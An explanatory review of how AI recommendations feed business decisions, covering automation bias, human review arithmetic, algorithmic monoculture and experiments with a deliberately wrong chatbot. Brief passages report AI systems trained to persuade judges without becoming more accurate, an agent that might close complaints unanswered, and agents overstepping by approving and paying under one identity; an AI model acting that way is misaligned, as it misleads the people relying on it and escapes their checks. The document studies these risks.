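# Wrong business decisions from AI recommendations and the loss of human judgement

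## How an AI recommendation becomes a business decision

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, set prices, screen job applicants, approve loans, settle insurance claims and advise executives. Firms sometimes act on output that is wrong. An AI recommendation is any output, such as a score, forecast, price, draft or piece of advice, that a person or firm may accept or reject before acting. An automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Either can cost a firm money and displace the skill, discretion, empathy and willingness to answer for the result that people used to bring to a decision.

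The problem commonly starts when a manager asks a chatbot a question, acts on its polished answer, and later finds that the answer did not fit the business. *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership* (Yahnite, 2026) describes a case that came close to this. The chief executive of a $2 million company arrived at a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation to use ZoomInfo, software for finding sales leads. Yahnite, whom the company had hired to advise on sales, preferred a rival product, Apollo, as a better match for its budget and needs. Yahnite sells this kind of advice and gives no figures on how either product performed, so the story proves little about chatbots. It does show how a chatbot's recommendation can reach a meeting where someone who knows the firm can object.

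### From prompt to consequence

An AI recommendation passes through five stages: data or prompt, output, human review, adoption and consequence. An error can enter at almost any stage, and it is easiest to catch before adoption.

In the software case, the fault was probably in the prompt. A chatbot has no access to a firm's budget or contracts unless someone supplies them, and a short question tends to get an answer suited to an average firm. Systems that learn from records have a similar weakness in their data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum that selects patients for extra care. It was meant to find patients with high medical need, but it predicts medical costs. Patients with poor access to care have lower costs, so their costs understate their need, and a clinician who sees only the score cannot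 detect this.

At the output stage, the system turns its inputs into a number or text that can look more reliable than it is. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who says an advantage of statistical models is that they report a standard error, a measure of how far an estimate might be off. A standard error covers only uncertainty within the model. It does not show whether the model is predicting the wrong thing, such as costs when the hospital cares about need, and a chatbot's advice usually comes with no such measure.

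Human review is a step in which a person can approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect. Departing from the recommendation is called an override. The decision depends heavily on who is reviewing. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment from before ChatGPT in which researchers told 140 senior US executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. They then asked the executives how likely they were to invest and how much money they would commit. Given the same advice, some committed up to 18% more than others.

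The researchers sorted the executives into sceptics, who kept control and did not follow the system; interactors, who weighed its advice alongside their own view; and delegators, who largely handed the decision over, partly to reduce the risk they felt. The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced the executives, not whether they caught mistakes. Outside the laboratory, time pressure and the effort of checking add to that influence.

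Adoption is the step where the firm acts on the recommendation by, for example, signing a contract, placing an order or turning down an applicant. Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a phone company's model correctly identifies the customers most likely to leave, and the company sends them all a discount. The discount is wasted on the many who are moving abroad or have already signed with a competitor. The company needed to know which customers a discount would keep, and the model didn't predict that. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to developers designing many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, even though a decision intervenes in the situation it is about. An intervention can even help a prediction come true. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a court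 that sets higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can raise that risk.

A firm should be able to correct the earlier stages by comparing what happened with what the system recommended, but it often sees the outcomes of only some decisions. A shop that bought too many coats will still have some left in March, but a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never learns that the applicant would have repaid, so it has no record of the mistake.

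### The systems in use in late 2026

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of US businesses used AI in early 2026. Their figures come from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Among adopters, 52% used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. A firm can use AI for strategy without relying on it, so researchers have to measure reliance separately.

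A predictive score rates the chance of a future event in a person's life, such as a loan default, an insurance claim or success in a job. Wang and colleagues list commercial examples, including Upstart for borrowers, HireVue for job applicants and Velogica for life insurance applicants. Many of these scores lead directly to automated decisions. Upstart advertised that roughly three quarters of its loans were fully automated, and Velogica advertised that humans underwrote under 5% of applications.

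Scores go wrong when they predict a poor stand-in for what the firm cares about, as with medical costs, or when the people they rate differ from those in the training data. Some US jurisdictions adopted a pre-trial risk tool although violent reoffending there was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, and they detained too many people as a result. Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Epic, a health-software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that warns of sepsis, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 in 2021. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

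Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until developers show how their systems avoid these flaws. Their argument is based on eight applications chosen for their impact, so it cannot show how often scores are wrong in general. Loan officers also rely on imperfect proxies and outdated experience, so only a direct comparison can show whether a score does worse than the person it replaced.

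Forecasting and pricing models predict quantities, such as next month's demand or the effect of a price on sales. They extrapolate from past records, so they do badly when the market changes. The records can also be misleading in less obvious ways. If a shop ran out of umbrellas in a wet October, its sales data show how many it had in stock rather than how many customers wanted, and a model trained on those data will recommend too few again. A pricing model has little evidence about the effect of prices the firm has never charged. These errors tend to show up in the accounts within a few months, whereas the mistake of rejecting a good job applicant seldom does.

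A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write prose. When a firm asks it for advice, it may invent facts, or give advice that is sound in general but wrong for that firm. Invented facts, usually called "hallucinations", are now less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

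Plausible errors are harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems more persuasive to the people judging them, but not more accurate. The judges' approval was an imperfect measure of accuracy, just as medical cost is an imperfect measure of medical need. An executive who judges a sales strategy by how convincing it reads is therefore relying on a quality that training can improve without improving the strategy.

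AI agents carry out a series of actions by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools for taking actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. A business might use one to order stock or email customers. An agent can place an order that a chatbot would only have suggested, so recommending and acting become a single step, and a person reviews the decision only if the firm requires it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that because agents work with less oversight, they have more room to misread what the user wanted. An agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them unanswered.

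An AI agent's access to company systems matters as much as its accuracy. In most companies, one employee orders, another approves and another pays, so a mistake or fraud has to get past several people. An agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can end this separation by carrying out all three steps under one identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026).

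Anthropic's own usage data look fairly reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by customers' AI agents), 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, the sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a mistake is often easier to undo than a mistaken payment.

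Many firms let AI agents retrieve information but not take actions. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports this restriction at 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and 100% of wholesalers. Software teams are more permissive. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) covers organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents allowed some changes to live software on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Part of this large drop may be due to differences in who responded each month.

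Some business writing calls all these products "cognitive" systems. The label comes from IBM, whose Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM proclaimed a "cognitive era" in October 2015 in an announcement by Hamm, *The Rise of Cognitive Business* (2015). In CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, IBM's research head, John Kelly, preferred "cognitive" to "artificial" because the systems were supposed to augment human thinking with hypotheses and recommendations, and to have no autonomy.

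### Too much reliance and too little

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when a furniture buyer orders 4,000 garden chairs because of a forecast inflated by a hotel's one-off order. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a bakery manager dismisses a correct forecast of a quiet week, bakes the usual amount and throws a third of it away. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses that this requires the person to be able to tell the difference.

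Two tendencies lead people to misuse AI recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence and stop looking for errors. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. Neither is quite the same as trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do, so a claims clerk can distrust a system and still have to follow it.

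How often people agree with a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A manager who accepts them all exercises no judgement and makes 90 good decisions, but overrelies on the system in the other 10 cases. A more suspicious colleague rejects 20 recommendations, including 8 of the 10 bad ones, and chooses well in those 8 cases. The other 12 were good, and the colleague replaces them with bad choices. The colleague therefore makes only 86 good decisions, so review that catches most of the errors can still leave a firm worse off.

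Researchers have only recently begun to measure this case by case. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that did so with objective measures, but 20 of them tested novices, so the results may not fully apply to experienced buyers or underwriters.

### Four meanings of lost judgement

"Loss of human judgement" can refer to any of four losses, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. The most immediate is that reviewers catch fewer errors. A person still reviews the recommendations but approves whatever appears on the screen, so if ten in every hundred are bad, all ten go through.

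People can lose skills even when every AI recommendation is right. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a system now does the work that kept it in practice. Yahnite worries that junior sales staff may never acquire some abilities at all, because they learn negotiation and how to take rejection through routine tasks that firms are now automating. The harm appears later, when a firm needs someone to spot a bad forecast but nobody there has ever made a forecast.

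Another complaint is that automated decisions handle exceptional cases badly because they remove discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule or score in a particular case. A loan officer with discretion can consider that an applicant's income fell for one year because of a parent's illness, while a score with no field for the reason reflects only the fall. Discretion also lets an officer favour friends, but without it, or some other way to contest a result, even an obvious mistake can stand. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and left them no recourse. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), even Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to financial firms, says that companies still need human review for cases where judgement matters.

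Accountability is also lost, because executives, the IT department and the model's developer can each hold another responsible for the result. Pearce told Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." The delegators in the executive experiment suggest a motive for leaving responsibility unclear, since a recommendation can protect an executive from blame if the investment fails.

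The standard statement of this worry is a line attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ..." IBM's website quotes the line, but its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the manual page to a February 2017 social-media post by someone who later lost the original in a flood, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy.

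The argument is about responsibility, not competence, so it would bar even a machine that never erred from making management decisions. It allows AI recommendations as long as a person makes the decision. It depends on the unstated premise that every management decision needs a decision-maker whom others can hold accountable. It doesn't ensure that this person will decide well, since a manager who signs every recommendation without reading it still follows the rule.

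One objection to the opening claim, raised in a discussion on Andy Masley's blog, is that accountability is meant to change or stop bad behaviour, and developers already do this to AI systems by training them. This is a strong objection if the aim is to reduce future mistakes. But retraining a model does not compensate the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused, or give them a reason, so someone at the bank has to answer for the decision.

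## Theories of why people accept wrong advice and when a human check helps

Having a person make the final decision gives others someone to hold responsible, but it does not necessarily improve the decision. Researchers have compared people's predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate.

### The case against human judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a forecast from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation combines the evidence, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)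 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did at least as well in all of them, if one study that Meehl had mistakenly scored as a win for the clinicians is counted as a tie.

One of these early studies compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year students' grades from an aptitude test and their school marks. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality scores, an eight-page form about each student's background and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

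Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies that compared people's judgement with a formula's, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole violations to the bankruptcy of firms. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, people were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as 60% right against 50%. In most of the studies, people had more information than the formula used, which gave them an advantage. Their experience made little difference.

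In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how the researchers analysed them. A firm that replaced an expert with a tested formula would therefore often see no gain in accuracy. Grove and Meehl still prefer the formula when the two are equally accurate, because it usually costs less than a meeting of experts.

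The formula can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) looked at graduate students whom a committee had admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department and whom the faculty rated some years later. Dawes put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19.

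The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. The data also leave out everyone the committee rejected, which tends to lower the correlation for the committee's ratings in particular. Even 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in how the students turned out.

Dawes's explanation is that people, especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own observations did.

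People also weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, so a simple model of an expert's habits can do better than the expert. The evidence from lending is less clear. When 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, they were right 74% of the time, and models of their habits were right 72% of the time. Another researcher then rescaled the financial ratios and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on, so the result depended on how the ratios were scaled.

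All these comparisons need an outcome that researchers can score, so they leave out mistakes in choosing what to predict, such as predicting medical costs instead of medical need.

### Broken legs and Weizenbaum's choices

Meehl also gave the best-known exception. An equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and nobody would stick with 84% after that. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare event, and together they may affect quite a few cases.

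A shop manager who knows that the road outside will be closed next month has a broken-leg fact that the sales forecast lacks. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested something similar with house prices. Their AI model valued each house from a table of figures, and people saw its valuation and a photograph that the model lacked. People who had both were more accurate than people alone or the model alone. A person can also help by interpreting the same information differently. But Hemmer and colleagues note that in most earlier studies, people working with a high-performing AI did worse than the AI alone.

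Grove and Meehl doubt that most overrides resemble the broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. When a prediction has only two possible answers, the person and the formula are equally accurate wherever they agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If people were right in more than half of those cases, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they generally aren't, so their departures from the formula must tend to be wrong. People remember the overrides that prevented a mistake but forget those that caused one.

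A hip cast justifies overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is almost certain that the leg is broken and that a person in a hip cast won't go. A recruiter's sense that a candidate "lacks drive" is weaker grounds for an override, because the recruiter may have misread the candidate and nobody knows how well that impression predicts performance.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. Many disagreements with the equation arise because the person weighed the same facts inconsistently, not because they deliberately overrode it. Some good overrides could be hidden among these careless disagreements, and banning those good overrides would make people's predictions even worse. Grove and Meehl suggest departing from the equation only on clear-cut grounds. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice, though researchers have since measured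 overrides inside firms.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection to handing decisions to machines. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding, a calculation that a programmer can in principle automate, from choosing, which takes judgement that draws on a person's values and experience of life. Weizenbaum concluded that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He was partly replying to John McCarthy, another computer scientist, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer.

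Meehl's evidence concerns only how well people predict, so it does not address Weizenbaum's argument. A bank can use repayment records to calculate the chance that a borrower who has missed two payments will catch up. But whether it should give that borrower three more months after a flood depends partly on what the bank thinks it owes its customers, which it cannot learn from those records.

The distinction is hard to apply because most business decisions involve both a forecast and a choice about what matters, and a manager who dislikes the forecast can always say that the case calls for judgement. Managers who use a formula for the forecast can still treat people humanely. Grove and Meehl point out that a doctor who prescribes penicillin because studies favour it can still be kind to the patient.

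### Why reviewers let errors through

A reviewer can only use a broken-leg fact after noticing it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied why people miss such facts, starting in aircraft cockpits. In a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

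In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later described the problem as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. This leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts, such as paying a duplicate invoice because the software recommended it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, such as overlooking a duplicate invoice because the software didn't flag it.

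In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

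Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. A firm that removes an AI system because its users sometimes follow its mistakes could therefore end up with more mistakes.

Excessive trust doesn't explain these students' errors well. They guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In a separate study, Skitka told 70 students exactly how reliable a computer and a set of gauges were, and asked which they would follow when the two disagreed. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make these errors mainly because they don't check the other evidence, rather than because they check it and dismiss it.

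Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows a system without consulting the contradictory evidence, and strong automation bias when the person knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. They cite US Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, who followed their system's threat classifications even though they had seen that the system was unreliable. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, which is closer to the weak form.

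A firm needs different remedies for staff who don't check the evidence and staff who check it but still trust the system. Putting the photographs of a damaged car next to the recommended payout might help a claims handler who never opens the file. It would do little for one who has seen the photographs and still assumes the recommendation is right. If the handler has only ten seconds per claim, workload rather than bias explains why they accept a wrong payout.

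In another of Skitka's studies, with 144 students, adding a second person to watch the screen made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Telling students that they must verify the instructions had no reliable effect either. Teaching them specifically about automation bias lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices.

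Students in laboratory experiments have less at stake and fewer distractions than a finance director, and nobody criticizes them for slowing things down.

Automation can also make the reviewer's job harder. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines industrial control rooms, where designers automated a process because they considered the operator unreliable, then left the operator to handle whatever could not be automated. The remaining work is harder because the easy parts have been automated. It also requires skills that fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of watching a screen.

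Bainbridge also argued that if a firm uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it is made. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. People also need time to switch from watching to acting, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes, and they have the least time when something has gone wrong.

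The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to people who check the output of large language models. An accountant who used to write reports and now only approves them is in much the same position as the control-room operator. The analogy is weaker for skills that the accountant still uses elsewhere.

### Who gets the blame

Reviewers may also accept advice that they suspect is wrong, because a recommendation can shield them from blame just as it shields an executive. This can be a rational response to how a firm assigns blame. Let *q* be the probability the reviewer assigns to a recommendation being wrong and an override correcting it. If a wrong override and a wrong acceptance would harm the firm equally, it should want an override whenever *q* is above one half. But suppose that a wrong override brings the reviewer three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance.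 Overriding then carries an expected blame of 3(1 − *q*), and accepting carries *q*, so the reviewer is better off accepting unless *q* is above three quarters. The reviewer would therefore accept recommendations that they think are 60% or 70% likely to be wrong.

Sometimes the reviewer takes the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that blaming the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened, can protect the system and the organisation behind it.

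One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but blaming them for the accident drew attention away from the people who had designed the panel. Elish draws on a few well-documented accidents, which show how this happens but not how often.

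A clerk who has to approve hundreds of automated refusals a day could easily end up in the same position. The executive who bought the system can blame its recommendation, while the clerk's name is on the approval. If the clerk expects more blame for accepting a bad recommendation than for rejecting a good one, the incentive reverses. If the expected blame is three times as great, the clerk is better off overriding whenever *q* is above one quarter, and starts rejecting recommendations that are probably right.

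### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can catch most of an AI's errors and still lower accuracy, like the suspicious manager who rejected 12 good recommendations along with 8 bad ones. A short formula shows when this happens. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The correct outputs that survive review make up *p*(1 − *f*) of all decisions, and the corrected errors add (1 − *p*)*d*. So:

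accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Without review, accuracy is *p*, so review helps only if (1 − *p*)*d*, the share of recommendations it corrects, is greater than *pf*, the share it makes wrong. The table shows the results for one reviewer, who corrects 30% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs, on 1,000 recommendations from AI systems of different quality.

| AI accuracy before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Accuracy after review |
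|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 16 | 0.844 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 18 | 0.912 |
| 0.98 | 6 | 19.6 | 0.966 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. The break-even AI accuracy is *d*/(*d* + *f*), or about 94% here. To improve on a system that is right 98% of the time, this reviewer would have to catch more than 98% of its errors or overturn no more than about 6 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

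Overrides help only if they are right more often than wrong, which is the same test Grove and Meehl applied to the broken leg. The reviewer is right in 30 of 48 overrides when the AI's accuracy is 0.90, but in only about 6 of 26 when it is 0.98.

A value of 0.30 for *d* is not unusually pessimistic, since the students in Skitka's first experiment resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, even with the correct information in front of them. *d* may also fall when a firm buys a better system, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. Review would then become less useful even faster than the table suggests.

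Firms can improve the result by choosing which cases to review. Suppose the system with 98% accuracy can flag 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 10 of its 20 errors. A reviewer who sees only the flagged cases corrects 3 errors and spoils 1.8 correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 98.1% instead of falling to 96.6%. This works only if the system is good at flagging the cases where errors are more likely.

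Mistakes usually differ in cost, which an accuracy rate doesn't measure. If an uncorrected AI error costs *L* and a wrongly overturned output costs *K*, review saves money when (1 − *p*)*dL* is greater than *pfK*, before counting the reviewer's wages. Here *p* is the AI's accuracy, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

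In a hypothetical firm, a system approves invoices with 98% accuracy. All its errors are fraudulent invoices that it lets through, at an average loss of $5,000, and each wrong override by the human reviewer delays a genuine payment, at a cost of $100. For every 1,000 invoices, the reviewer catches six fraudulent ones, which saves $30,000, and wrongly overrides about 20 genuine ones, which costs $1,960. The firm makes more mistakes with the reviewer than without, but it loses less money. At this level of accuracy, such a reviewer reduces losses whenever an uncorrected error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a wrong override.

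A human check can also raise accuracy but lose money. For example, an online shop's system handles small refund claims with 90% accuracy, and its errors are $20 refunds to people who didn't deserve them. Each time a reviewer wrongly refuses an honest customer, the shop loses $60 in future business. If the reviewer stops 30 undeserved refunds in 1,000 claims but refuses 18 honest customers, accuracy rises to 91.2%. The shop saves $600 on the refunds and loses $1,080 in future business.

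### When many firms use the same model

A firm can get all this right for itself and still contribute to a problem that affects everyone. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where "monoculture" means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluators.

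If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the first firm to hire takes the top candidate and the second gets the next one. If the second firm has its own independent ranking, it gets its first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. This advantage can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, it can be sensible for each firm to choose the algorithm even though the two together make worse hires than they would have made with their less accurate evaluators. The proof doesn't show how common those conditions are in real labour markets.

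When employers use the same model, an applicant whom one of them wrongly rejects has much less chance of being accepted by another. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is one in ten. Real employers fall somewhere in between, because they look for different things but their human recruiters share some prejudices.

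A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same model as the first. A manager might check a chatbot's sales forecast with another company's product without realising that both run on the same model. If the two forecasts agree, they may contain the same error.

People tend to find advice convincing when an AI system's separate assessments agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that assessed both photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed were still more likely to follow the advice, including when it was wrong.

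## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice

The used-car experiment worked because the researchers knew when the AI system was wrong. A firm rarely knows this when it has to decide, so much of the evidence on how people handle bad advice comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors or use questions whose answers they already know. These experiments can measure how much wrong advice people correct and how much right advice they wrongly override, which together determine whether human review helps.

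### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question. They adapted the questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

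In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, and add a short explanation each time.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and faulty advice lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

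These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research written for managers, presents the 25 points as the gain when people consulted the chatbot, but that gain was probably larger. If an unopened chat window has no effect, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points on the puzzles where people asked for it, and faulty advice lowered it by about 27.

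Some press reports say people accepted 73% of the wrong answers and others say 80%. Both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. So they corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers they received, below the 30% assumed for the reviewer in the earlier table.

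Neither figure is a share of all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. In the first experiment, people followed the wrong answer on only about 42% of all such puzzles, because they often did not open the chat.

The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, and many of those wrong answers were presumably the same tempting ones that the chatbot gave. Someone who already believed that the ball cost 10 cents counts as having followed the chatbot if it said the same. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage because it excludes mistakes that people would have made anyway.

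Shaw and Nave count each acceptance of a wrong answer as cognitive surrender. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. But the experiments recorded people's answers, not how hard they thought, so a participant who carefully worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

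The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), 5 points better than people did alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, they would do better without the chatbot only if it were wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. A firm can lose money at a much lower error rate if one wrong answer costs far more than a right answer saves.

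The planted error rate makes it hard to apply the results to firms. Most people find that chatbots get simple puzzles right, so these participants had some reason to trust this one. They also saw far more errors than they would with a good commercial system, which gave them more chances to become suspicious. An accounts clerk who sees one mistake in 200 invoices gets much less warning.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each puzzle, and people were no less sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong. They did, however, tend to be more confident in their right answers than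 in their wrong ones.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested whether time pressure makes people rely on the chatbot. Some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no time limit. The third experiment was online, with 450 people. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

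The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people got right. In the second experiment, the two chatbot columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, so those figures are more extreme.

| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
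| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

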